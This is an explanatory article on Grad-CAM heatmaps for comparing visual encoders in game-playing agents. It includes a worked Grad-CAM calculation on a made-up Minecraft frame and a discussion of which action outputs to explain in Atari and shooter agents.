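# Grad-CAM heatmaps for comparing visual encoders in game-playing agents

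## Game-playing agents, visual encoders and heatmaps

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) draws a heatmap over an image to show which regions a neural network's internal features link to a chosen output. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the method for networks that process photographs. Given a photograph and the label "dog", it produces a coarse map of the regions that matter for that label. Researchers have since applied it to agents that play video games from the screen image, where the output is a key press or mouse movement and the heatmap is drawn over a frame of the game.

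These heatmaps can help researchers compare visual encoders, the parts of agents that turn the picture into a list of numbers. Many encoders are free to download, but an agent's score explains little about why one works better than another. In *Visual Encoders for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning in Modern Video Games*, Schäfer, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested 22 encoders in three games and used Grad-CAM maps to inspect them. Their agent is simple enough that it is easy to follow how it processes a frame.

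### From a frame to a key press

In the study's Minecraft task, the agent arrives in a new block world and has one minute to chop a tree. It receives a first-person picture of the game twenty times a second. Software resizes each picture to the size the encoder requires, often 224 × 224 pixels, and normalises the colours. With three colour values per pixel, a picture of that size is about 150,000 numbers. The encoder turns these into a much shorter list called an embedding. The largest version of DINOv2 in the study, a general-purpose image encoder from Meta, produces an embedding of 1,024 numbers. Across all the encoders, the length ranges from 192 to 7,200.

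In the policy, a small network maps the embedding to 512 numbers, and a recurrent network combines these with a hidden state, which is a running summary of earlier frames. Another small network then outputs one number per action. Minecraft needs ten, with eight for buttons such as walking forward, jumping and attacking, and two for horizontal and vertical mouse movement. Each button's number is an action logit, a raw score that is converted to a probability. A logit of 0 gives a 50 percent chance of pressing the button, and a logit of 2 gives about 88 percent. The mouse outputs are amounts of movement, so they aren't converted. The game carries out the actions and produces the next frame.

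Other agents vary this design. *Cortex* (Malyshau, 2026) describes an agent for the shooter Quake whose policy has no memory beyond the last 300 milliseconds. For each of four frames, the policy receives 41 vectors, 40 of which correspond to particular places on the screen. It outputs 36 logits for keys and mouse buttons, plus the mouse movement. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a gamepad agent that converts each frame into 256 vectors and generates 16 successive actions at a time. In both agents, the policy receives many vectors with known positions, whereas the Minecraft agent's policy can learn where the tree stands only from what a single vector preserves. For some newer agents, developers retrain a vision-language model to produce keyboard and mouse actions instead of using a separate encoder and policy of this kind, as *From Game Generation to Game Playing*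 (2026) describes.

### How the parts learn

Schäfer and Malyshau both used behaviour cloning, which is learning by copying. The training data are pairs $(o, a)$ of a frame $o$ and the action $a$ that a human player took on seeing it. The policy proposes an action $\hat{a}$ for the same frame, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the average mismatch small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,l(a, \hat{a})\,]$$

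Here $l$ is the squared error for mouse movements and, for buttons, the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities. Schäfer and colleagues used 40 minutes of Minecraft data, while Magne and colleagues used 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games.

A known weakness of copying human players is that a small mistake leads the agent to a frame they rarely or never reached, where it has little or nothing to copy. Malyshau suspects this happened to the Quake agent, which got through the opening door, the button room and the descent behind the gate in all 40 test runs but never finished the level.

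Reinforcement learning needs no recordings, because the agent acts, the game returns a reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) points out that games suit this method well because they run faster than real time and the score can serve as the reward. The method has produced superhuman players of single games, but they are narrow and expensive to train. Much of the earlier work on heatmaps for game agents studies reinforcement learning on Atari games such as Pong and Breakout.

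Either way, there is a choice about the encoder. In end-to-end training the encoder starts from random weights, and the same loss that trains the policy also trains the encoder, so the game shapes its features. The alternative is a pre-trained encoder, which has already learned from a large collection of real-world images, for instance by matching photographs to captions. In the 22-encoder study the researchers froze the pre-trained encoders: their weights stayed fixed and only the policy learned. This is cheap, since one can compute every embedding once and store it. The worry is that Minecraft's cubes look nothing like photographs. (There is a middle way, too. Magne's team started from a pre-trained encoder and went on training it.)

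A frozen encoder gives the same embedding for a frame whatever policy follows it, but a policy can learn to play well even from a poor embedding. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, reports on five Pong agents whose encoders had untrained random weights. All five finished with scores between +16 and +20, on a scale from −21 to +21, although they took at least 8.9 times as many steps to reach an average score of zero as an agent with a trained encoder. Good play is therefore not proof that the encoder learned anything about the game.

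### Feature maps, tokens and gradients

Grad-CAM works on an encoder's internal computations, which depend on the type of encoder. A convolutional encoder slides small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that is high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. On a Minecraft frame, one feature map might be high along the brown bark of a tree trunk and near zero over the sky, although real feature maps are seldom this clear. The grids get coarser deeper in the network. The Impala ResNet, a small convolutional encoder common in game research, reduces a 128 × 128 frame to 32 feature maps of 15 × 15 cells, which are joined end to end to form a 7,200-number embedding. Each cell represents a square of the frame roughly nine pixels wide but draws on a wider area around it.

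A vision transformer divides the image into squares instead of sliding filters over it. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) turned each square into a vector called a patch token. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ with squares of side $P$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ patch tokens, so a 224 × 224 frame with 14-pixel squares gives 256. In a frame from the shooter Counter-Strike, one token might start from a square that holds an enemy's head and the next from a square of bare grey wall. In every layer, an operation called attention gives each token a weighted mix of information from the others, so after a few layers the wall's token may carry information about the enemy beside it.

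Many vision transformers add one more vector, the class token, which does not correspond to any image patch. It gathers information from all the patches, and its final state represents the whole image. If the class token encodes that an enemy stands left of the crosshair, we can't infer the enemy's location from the token's position, because the token has no position on the screen.

The remaining ingredient is the gradient. It is the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly. Suppose the logit for firing is 1.00, and brightening a pixel on the enemy's helmet by 0.01 raises it to 1.02. The gradient of the logit with respect to that pixel is then 2. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, put this in terms of a straight-line approximation. Near a particular image $I_0$, a score $S$ behaves like

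$$S(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

so a pixel with a large entry in $w$ is one where a small change moves the score a lot. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel, or for every cell of every feature map. Training uses the same calculation, but there it is the weights that change. For a heatmap the weights stay as they are. The approximation holds only close to $I_0$, and it is a poor guide to what would happen if the enemy were gone altogether.

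### Saliency maps

A saliency map is any heatmap meant to show which parts of an input matter to a model's output. Gradient methods colour each pixel by the size of its gradient; Simonyan's is the oldest one discussed here. Perturbation methods alter one part of the image at a time, rerun the network and record how much the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered parts of photographs, while *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) blurred one small spot of the game screen at a time and summed the squared changes in the action logits. Class activation methods combine the feature maps of a late layer into one heatmap, weighting each map by its importance to the chosen output. Grad-CAM computes those weights from gradients.

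The last family applies only to transformers and uses their attention weights. Attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), multiplies these weights through the layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the class token. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that this estimate is the same for every output. For a given game frame, rollout therefore produces the same map for jumping and attacking, while Grad-CAM can produce a different map for each.

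### What "attends to" can mean

Papers in this area often describe their heatmaps as showing what an agent or encoder attends to. Greydanus and colleagues used this wording for Atari agents that have no attention operation. *DynaFLIP* (2026), which uses Grad-CAM to compare frozen encoders for robots, also uses it. The wording can mean that the embedding contains some piece of information, that the action output is locally sensitive to a region, or that the agent's behaviour depends on what is in that region. Each of these claims needs a different kind of evidence.

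A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that tests whether a known fact can be recovered from an embedding. To probe for an enemy's position, one collects frames labelled with the true position, fits the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. *Learning Task-Independent Game State Representations from Unlabeled Images* (2022) did this with variables taken from the games' internal state. Probe results are useful for choosing a frozen encoder, because a policy cannot recover information that the encoder has discarded. According to *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), earlier probing work had never shown that good probe results go with good play. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024), a benchmark of picture puzzles, now provides some evidence that they do. Agents whose encoders scored higher on the probe needed fewer steps to reach 80 percent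 success, with a correlation of −0.81.

But an embedding can contain information that the network doesn't use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, collected cases from language models where a probe found a property that the model turned out not to need. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, clearly demonstrate this in a vision transformer that counted black shapes on an empty grid. They copied patch tokens from one image's run into another's at a chosen layer and checked whether the count changed. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from a shape's token with over 90 percent accuracy, yet swapping the token had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did badly, but the swap could change an answer of 1 to 2. Although this was one network on toy images rather than a game agent, it shows that finding information in an embedding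 is not enough to conclude that the network uses it.

A Grad-CAM map with an action logit as its target comes closest to showing local sensitivity, which is what gradients measure. Schäfer and colleagues introduce their maps as a way to understand "what information is captured by the trained visual encoders". With action logits as targets, the maps cannot quite do that, because they depend on the policy as well as the encoder. An encoder might record the position of every cloud, but the sky can stay blank on the map if the policy's weights cancel that information out. The maps are still useful for choosing an encoder. They need no labels and hardly any computation, and they can give an early warning, for example if the logit for attacking is sensitive to the row of items at the bottom of the screen and not to the tree.

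Behaviour is harder, because it unfolds over many frames. Greydanus's Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time. As the ball came towards it, the saliency map marked the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a fixed routine against a predictable opponent. They may be right, but they blurred only the current frame, and this agent has a memory, so the ball's path in earlier frames could still have influenced the paddle's movement. Deflecting the ball in mid-flight and seeing whether the agent still returns it would help distinguish these explanations. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) argues that, in general, saliency results alone cannot establish that a policy uses a feature, and so pairs them with tests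 of behaviour.

Someone who will run the agent on new levels, or after an update changes the graphics, most needs to know which parts of the screen it relies on. This is especially important with behaviour cloning, because training favours anything on the screen that predicts the human's next action, whether or not it is a sensible cue. The videos used to train NitroGen show the player's gamepad in a corner of the picture, with the pressed buttons lit up. Magne and colleagues masked that corner before training so that the model could not simply copy the buttons. Had they left it in, a heatmap might have highlighted the gamepad, but measuring how much the agent relied on it would have required covering the corner and letting the agent play.

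## How a Grad-CAM map is computed

Grad-CAM starts from a trained network, one image and two choices. The target is the single number to explain, such as the logit for attacking. The target layer is the layer of the encoder whose feature maps become the heatmap. The calculation is short enough that PyPI's *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, the package page of a software library called pytorch-grad-cam, sums it up in one line: "Weight the 2D activations by the average gradient". *Grad-CAM* gives it as two formulas:

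$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $y$ is the target, $A^k$ is the feature map of channel $k$, and $A^k_{ij}$ is its value in row $i$ and column $j$. $Z$ is the number of cells in the map. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

The whole calculation can be done by hand for a made-up Minecraft frame. Suppose the target layer has only two channels on a 2 × 2 grid. The top-left cell covers a tree trunk, the top-right the sky, the bottom-left a pond, and the bottom-right the wooden handle of the tool in the player's hand. Channel 1 responds to wood and channel 2 to flat blue areas. The target is the attack logit.

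### Weighting the channels

First, the software runs the frame through the encoder and the policy and stores the feature maps at the target layer:

$$A^1 = \begin{bmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{bmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{bmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{bmatrix}$$

In channel 1, the distant trunk produces a value of 1 and the nearby handle produces a 4. The final heatmap is computed from these grids, so it can't show any detail lost before the target layer. Researchers still usually choose the last convolutional layer, because its features tend to represent objects and their parts and still have positions on the screen. Those positions are lost once the network mixes all the cells together. *Grad-CAM* reports that the maps got steadily worse at earlier layers, whose features are more local.

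Next comes the backward pass. The software sets the gradient to 1 at the target and to 0 at every other output, then works back to the target layer. For the Minecraft agent this discards whatever the frame does to the other nine outputs. In the original work on photographs, $y$ was the score for a class before its conversion to a probability, but any number will do if the network computes it by differentiable steps. In the example, the gradients are:

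$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^1} = \begin{bmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^2} = \begin{bmatrix}-1 & -2\\ -1 & 0\end{bmatrix}$$

Increasing the wood value in the top-left cell by 0.1 would raise the attack logit by about 0.2. More blue in three of the four cells would lower the logit, most steeply in the sky.

Grad-CAM can in principle be applied to a frozen encoder, because freezing only stops the weights from changing. In practice, stored embeddings aren't enough, so the encoder has to process the frame again. Software also often stops tracking gradients through frozen layers to save memory. The Grad-CAM code in AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite images, records no gradient for a frozen layer unless the user turns on an option that tracks gradients from the input image onwards.

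Grad-CAM then averages each channel's gradient over all positions to get one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{2+0+0+0}{4} = 0.5, \qquad \alpha_2 = \frac{-1-2-1+0}{4} = -1$$

The weight gives the overall direction of a channel's effect (more wood raises the logit, more blue lowers it) and its rough strength, but not where on the screen the effect occurs. *Grad-CAM* calls the weight a "partial linearization" of the network after the target layer. The weight relies on the same straight-line approximation as Simonyan's pixel gradients, but starts from the feature maps instead of the pixels, so it too holds only for small changes.

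### Adding up the maps

The software multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results cell by cell:

$$0.5\begin{bmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{bmatrix} - 1\begin{bmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}0.5 & -1\\ -1 & 2\end{bmatrix}$$

This step restores spatial information, but only about the positions of the features. It discards how much each channel contributed, so a cell with a sum of zero may contain no relevant feature or two whose contributions cancel.

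The channel weights can be informative on their own, but summing the weighted channels hides them. The 2019 version of *Grad-CAM* uses a separate method to name the channels of a scene-recognition network. For a picture of a bookshop, the channels with high positive weights included "book" and "shelf", and those with negative weights included "sky" and "road". A similar list for a game agent would reveal that the attack logit rises with wood and falls with blue, which the finished heatmap can't show.

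ReLU then removes the negative cells:

$$L = \begin{bmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{bmatrix}$$

ReLU keeps the cells that count towards attacking and sets the rest to zero, so the sky and the pond, which counted against it, now look the same as a cell that made no difference. The researchers reasoned that negative regions in a photograph probably belong to other objects. On a benchmark for locating objects in photographs, leaving out ReLU raised the error from 59.65 to 74.98 percent. Using the largest gradient in each channel instead of the mean raised the error only slightly, to 59.96 percent.

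The finished map is four times as strong at the handle as at the trunk, even though the gradient at the handle is zero in both channels. Averaging the gradients causes this fault.

### From a small grid to a coloured overlay

The map has as many cells as the target layer, which is 4 in the example and 14 × 14 for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the image classifier used in many of the original experiments. Software enlarges the map to fit the frame, normally by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between cell centres with weighted averages of the nearest cells. This step produces the smooth edges of a typical heatmap but adds no new measurements. In the example, the middle of the screen, where Minecraft draws its crosshair, would get 0.625, the average of all four cells, even though no cell is centred there.

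The coarse grid affects small or thin objects most. When the researchers used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for outlining objects, the method missed some bicycles, and they suspected that the 14 × 14 grid was too coarse for such thin shapes. Grad-CAM could also miss a distant enemy in Counter-Strike who takes up a fraction of a cell.

Then the software rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. The code in AiTLAS subtracts the map's own minimum and divides by its own maximum, so the example becomes

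$$\begin{bmatrix}0.25 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{bmatrix}$$

Rescaling keeps the map's pattern but removes its absolute strength. If every gradient in the example were a thousand times smaller, the attack logit would hardly respond to anything on the screen, yet the picture would look the same. This matters when comparing encoders, because the tree can look equally bright for two agents even if one agent's logit depends strongly on it and the other's barely does. Printing the largest raw value beside each picture would restore some of this information, although dividing by $Z$ tends to make raw values smaller on finer grids.

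Subtracting the minimum can also mislead. A nearly even map with values of 5, 5, 5 and 6 becomes 0, 0, 0 and 1, which looks like a single sharp spot. The subtraction has no effect when the minimum is already zero, as is common after ReLU.

A Grad-CAM map can be clear even when the network gives the mapped output a very low probability, as an experiment in *Grad-CAM* shows. The researchers made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about $10^{-20}$, but the map for "boxer" still marked the dog. *Grad-CAM* reasonably presents this as a sign that the method is robust to such tampering, but it also means that a map for attacking can be crisp in a frame where the agent is almost certain not to attack.

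The last step blends the map with the frame. AiTLAS weights the two equally by default and uses a colour scale that runs from blue at 0 through green and yellow to red at 1. MONAI, a library for medical images, instead maps the lowest value to 1 and the highest to 0 by default, so its most important region would be blue on the same colour scale.

Some tools also offer smoothing. One option in pytorch-grad-cam averages six maps, from the original image and its mirror image at three brightness levels each. According to PyPI, this centres the map better on objects. That seems harmless for photographs of dogs, since the mirrored image still shows a dog. In a mirrored Counter-Strike frame, however, an enemy on the left appears on the right, so a map for horizontal mouse movement would average two situations that call for opposite movements.

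### Evidence against an output

The cells that ReLU removes are sometimes the interesting ones. If an agent stands in front of a tree and doesn't attack, a researcher may want to know what is holding the logit down. *Grad-CAM* includes a variant for this that reverses the sign of every gradient before averaging:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j -\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The remaining steps are the same. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 1, the sum becomes $\begin{bmatrix}-0.5 & 1\\ 1 & -2\end{bmatrix}$, and ReLU leaves $\begin{bmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{bmatrix}$. The heatmap now highlights the sky and the pond instead of the trunk and the handle. This doesn't require a second backward pass, because the new map uses the negative entries of the original sum with their signs flipped.

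The researchers call these maps counterfactual explanations, because removing what lies in the highlighted regions should make the network more confident in the target. They illustrated the idea with a photograph of a cat and a dog. In the Minecraft frame, removing the pond should raise the attack logit. A map alone can't confirm this, because the gradient describes only small changes to the features.

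Using the gradient of a loss instead of a score can produce the reversed map by accident. *Grad-CAM* uses the gradient of a score, which rises with the evidence for the class. *Dilated Convolution with Learnable Spacings makes visual models more aligned with humans* (2024), a study of image classifiers, lists the same steps but describes $y$ as "the loss for class c". A loss normally falls as the evidence for the class increases, so following that wording literally would highlight the evidence against it. The code in AiTLAS also uses the name "loss", but for the sum of the chosen outputs, which gives the usual map.

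### Class activation mapping as a special case

The weighted sum of feature maps is older than Grad-CAM. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced it as class activation mapping, or CAM, for networks with one particular ending. In such a network, average pooling reduces each of the last feature maps to its mean, and a single linear layer multiplies the means by learned weights $w_k$ and adds them up to give the score of a class:

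$$S = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j A^k_{ij}$$

Since these are only sums, their order doesn't matter, and the score can also be written as

$$S = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j M_{ij}, \qquad M_{ij} = \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

The grid $M$ is the CAM map. Everything after the feature maps is linear, so the map's average is exactly the class score, apart from any constant the linear layer adds. Each cell's value is therefore that cell's share of the score.

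Applying Grad-CAM to the same network gives the same picture. Raising one cell of channel $k$ by a small amount raises the channel's mean by $1/Z$ of that amount, and the score by $w_k/Z$ of it. The gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_k}{Z}$$

in every cell of the channel. Averaging identical numbers changes nothing, so $\alpha_k = w_k/Z$ and

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{w_k}{Z} A^k\Big) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(M)$$

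Rescaling removes the factor $1/Z$. The only remaining difference is that Grad-CAM sets the negative cells to zero.

CAM's drawback is that it requires a network to have particular final layers. To use it on VGG-16, Zhou and colleagues removed the layers after the last group of convolutions, added a new convolutional layer, average pooling and an output layer, and trained the modified network on 1.3 million images. In most of the networks they modified, removing layers lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

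CAM can't produce a map for a typical game agent because no single weight $w_k$ links a feature map to an action logit. In the agent that Schäfer and colleagues built, for example, all the layers of the policy lie between the embedding and the action logits. Grad-CAM can produce a map without retraining because the backward pass works through all of those layers. But unlike CAM's values, Grad-CAM's don't account exactly for the logit. In the four-cell example, the values before ReLU add up to 0.5, but the attack logit could be 3 or −3.

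### The original tests

*Grad-CAM* first measured how well the maps locate objects. On the ImageNet localisation benchmark, a network has to name the main object in a photograph and draw a box around it. The researchers kept the part of each map above 15 percent of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. They used an unmodified VGG-16 that had never trained on boxes. The table gives the percentage of validation images each method got wrong. "Top-5" means the network had five guesses.

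| Method on VGG-16 | Localisation error, top-1 | Localisation error, top-5 | Classification error, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 56.51 | 46.41 | 30.38 |
| CAM (modified network) | 57.20 | 45.14 | 33.40 |
| Pixel gradients | 61.12 | 51.46 | 30.38 |
| c-MWP | 70.92 | 63.04 | 30.38 |

(c-MWP is a method that passes probabilities back through the network instead of gradients.)

The researchers stressed that Grad-CAM had a lower top-1 error than CAM, but the difference is 0.69 points, and CAM has the lower error when five guesses are allowed. Grad-CAM's top-1 lead probably isn't due to better maps, because a box counts only if the label is also right, and CAM's modified network got more labels wrong. Among the photographs with a correct first label, CAM's box was right about 64 percent of the time and Grad-CAM's about 62 percent. The test does show that Grad-CAM performs about as well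 as CAM without rebuilding the network.

Locating objects is also only an indirect test of faithfulness, the degree to which a map shows what the output depends on. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and fail the test. In a milder version of this problem, using the absolute value of each gradient cut the error from 59.65 to 58.19 percent but made the maps look slightly worse. The researchers also noted that the benchmark is a weak test of whether maps can tell classes apart, because most of its photographs contain only one class.

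For a more direct test of faithfulness, the researchers compared the maps with occlusion maps, which are made by masking one patch of the image at a time. Occlusion takes many runs of the network, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The rank correlation between the two kinds of map is 1 if they order the parts of an image identically from most to least important, and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Averaged over 2,510 photographs, it was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a pixel-gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass.

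On this basis they called Grad-CAM more faithful than all existing methods. The comparison supports the ranking of the methods they tried, but a correlation of 0.254 is weak. Its square is 0.065, so the order in one map accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, Grad-CAM and the occlusion map would agree about 59 percent of the time on which of two randomly chosen patches of a photograph matters more. Guided backpropagation would agree with the occlusion map about 56 percent of the time, and a coin toss would agree 50 percent of the time.

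Some of the disagreement may come from the occlusion maps. They depend on the size of the mask. The researchers tried sizes from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels and judged 35 × 35 a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. A masked photograph is also unlike the network's training images, so the network's score may change for reasons unrelated to the hidden object. Finally, an occlusion map can give different values to regions that count against a class, whereas Grad-CAM sets them all to zero, so the two can't match perfectly for many images. The average of 0.254 reflects both these effects and real errors in the Grad-CAM maps, and the experiment can't separate them.

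## Choosing which action output to explain

For a labelled photograph, the obvious output to explain is the network's score for the label, but a game frame has no label and a policy has many outputs. The Minecraft agent has eight button logits and two mouse outputs, and other agents also estimate future reward. Each output gives a different Grad-CAM map of the same frame, so the maps of two encoders are comparable only if they are computed for the same output.

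### One action's logit

The usual choice is the logit of the action the agent took. What that logit means depends on how the policy turns logits into actions. The Minecraft agent can press several buttons at once, and each logit sets the probability of one button. Atari agents normally pick exactly one action per frame. Their policies often use a softmax, which gives action $a$, with logit $h^a$, the probability

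$$p_a = \frac{e^{h^a}}{\sum_b e^{h^b}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the action probabilities unchanged. If a region of the screen raises every logit equally, it can therefore look bright on the chosen action's map without affecting the choice.

Suppose an agent in a space shooter chooses between FIRE and LEFT. The table shows the values of the signed map (the weighted sum of the feature maps before ReLU) at two places on the screen.

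| Target | Enemy | Lives counter |
|---|---|---|
| FIRE logit | 3 | 5 |
| LEFT logit | 1 | 5 |
| FIRE logit minus LEFT logit | 2 | 0 |

The FIRE map is brightest at the lives counter, which doesn't affect whether the agent fires or moves. Using the difference between the two actions' logits as the target removes the counter from the map but keeps the enemy. The gradient of this difference is easy to compute because it equals one logit's gradient minus the other's.

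With more than two actions, one has to pick a rival, and the action with the second-highest logit is a natural candidate. Another option is to use the logarithm of the chosen action's probability, whose gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_a}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{\partial h^a}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \sum_b p_b\,\frac{\partial h^b}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

This compares the chosen action with a probability-weighted average of all the actions. It works poorly when the agent is nearly certain ($p_a$ close to 1), because the two terms almost cancel and rescaling amplifies the remainder. The Minecraft buttons don't need this correction, since each logit is already a difference, $\log p - \log(1-p)$, between pressing the button and not pressing it.

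One can also compute a heatmap for an action the agent didn't take. If the agent moved left past an easy target, the FIRE heatmap shows what on the screen counted towards firing, but not why the agent moved left.

### Fully and partly trained Atari agents

*Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata, 2019) used the logit of the chosen action. The agents learned with A3C, which trains an actor to output the action logits and a critic to estimate future reward. The heatmaps were made only for the actor. The paper compared a Full Agent, trained on at least 40 million frames, with a Half Agent in Pong and the shooter BeamRider. The Half Agent trained on 20 million frames of BeamRider or 500,000 of Pong, the easier game.

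In Pong, the Full Agent averaged 21.00 over 100 games, the highest possible score, and the Half Agent averaged 14.99. The Half Agent's maps highlighted the ball in frames where the agent moved up to meet it. The Full Agent had found a shot that won every point and moved to the lower right corner after playing it, so the researchers inferred that it mostly wasn't reacting to the ball. In BeamRider, the Full Agent averaged 4,659 and the Half Agent 1,597. Both agents' maps highlighted the enemy saucers, the Full Agent's more intensely.

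That last difference is hard to interpret. If the researchers rescaled each map separately, as is usual, the maps no longer show differences in absolute strength. The two agents also often chose different actions in the same frame, so their maps explained different outputs. Mapping the same action for both agents would have removed this second problem.

In BeamRider, both agents fired all three torpedoes at the start of a level, whether or not there was a worthwhile target. Given 300 frames with the torpedoes unspent, the Full Agent chose a torpedo-firing action in 219, LEFTFIRE in 67 and another action in 14. The maps centred on the torpedo icons in the corner, even for actions that fire no torpedo. The icons may raise every action's logit, or they may influence which action the agent chooses. A map of the torpedo logit minus the LEFTFIRE logit would help distinguish these explanations.

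One of the researchers played one episode of each game to produce the frames for the comparison. This avoided favouring either agent's style of play, but frames chosen by hand do not show how often a pattern occurs, and the study has no count or score for the maps. Hickling and colleagues describe a more systematic approach by Dao and colleagues (2021), who grouped Atari frames with similar Grad-CAM maps so that a person has fewer to inspect.

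### Q-values and the critic

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that must surface before the oxygen bar at the bottom of the screen runs out. Weitkamp's agent never learned to surface, and its maps didn't highlight the bar as the oxygen ran out. The researchers suggest that the agent may never have connected the emptying bar with the end of the game. Maps of the actor's logits can't confirm this, because an agent could register that oxygen is low and expect little further reward without having learned any action that helps. A map of the critic's value could show this, but Weitkamp and colleagues left such maps to future work.

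Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, found a case of this kind. One of their agents used Q-values, which estimate the total future reward after each possible action, and normally took the action with the highest. Its network computed them in two streams, which the standard design combines as

$$Q_a = V + U_a - \bar{U}$$

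Here $V$ is the value of the situation regardless of the agent's action, $U_a$ is the advantage of action $a$, and $\bar{U}$ is the average advantage. This agent hadn't learned to surface either, yet guided backpropagation from the value stream marked the oxygen bar. Since $V$ is the same for every action, it doesn't affect which action has the highest Q-value. A map of one Q-value mixes the two streams, while a map of the difference between two Q-values cancels $V$ and leaves only the difference between the two actions' advantages.

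This doesn't prove that Weitkamp's agent detected its oxygen level, because it concerns a different agent. Rosynski and colleagues also report that Grad-CAM failed to highlight the oxygen bar in Seaquest, while guided backpropagation succeeded. The bar's absence from Weitkamp's heatmap could therefore be due to the agent, the action output chosen as the target, or Grad-CAM itself.

A value map can also reveal bugs that don't show up in the score. Another agent that Rosynski and colleagues were building scored over 3,000 points in Seaquest, about as many as a comparable working network. The advantage stream's gradients looked sensible, but the value stream's were strong and chaotic. They traced this to two programming errors: a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging the streams.

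### Whether the map changes with the action

A map for a chosen action helps explain that action only if a different action would give a different map. Rosynski and colleagues expected Grad-CAM to pick out the particular fish that the submarine was chasing or avoiding, but they found no visible relation between the map and the action taken. They suspect that averaging over all the feature maps hides the small differences between actions. Their choice of layer may also matter. They mostly used the first convolutional layer, where the maps looked best, but features that early tend to be simple local patterns that many actions can share.

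In *Visualization of deep reinforcement learning using Grad-CAM*, Joo and Kim (2019) applied the method to a trained Atari agent to show which part of the screen mattered when it acted. According to Hickling and colleagues, this was an A3C agent, its maps generally marked the more important parts of the screen, and Joo and Kim thought the maps would help experts more than the general public. In *Determining the Possibility of Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Grad-CAM*, Joo and Kim (2020) said of their earlier work that the visual layer was mostly detecting objects.

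In their 2020 study, Joo and Kim trained an agent on the shooter DemonAttack, gave it 1,000 frames from each of four other games, and mapped the action it predicted. The maps still marked objects, even though an action chosen for DemonAttack has little meaning in Pong. They scored how closely the maps matched the objects on the screen: 0.62 for Phoenix, 0.46 for Pong, 0.32 for Space Invaders and 0.17 for Seaquest. They then kept the convolutional layers, retrained the rest on each game, and report that the games with higher scores benefited more. With only four games, a random ordering would match the ranking by score one time in 24. The result suggests that such maps can show whether an encoder's features suit a new game, but a map that marks every object is weak evidence about why the agent chose a particular action.

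### Outputs with a sign

A mouse or joystick output has a direction as well as a size. Suppose positive values turn the camera right and negative values turn it left. In a Counter-Strike frame with an enemy on the left and a doorway on the right, the signed map might be −3 at the enemy and 1 at the doorway. ReLU sets the −3 to zero and rescaling raises the doorway to full brightness, so the final map shows only the evidence for turning right, even though the agent turns left towards the enemy.

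Reversing the target's sign whenever the output is negative fixes this. The same calculation gave a map of evidence against attacking in the Minecraft example, but here it gives the evidence for turning left. An output near zero needs both maps, because the agent may be looking straight ahead when nothing on the screen affects its aim or when two strong influences cancel.

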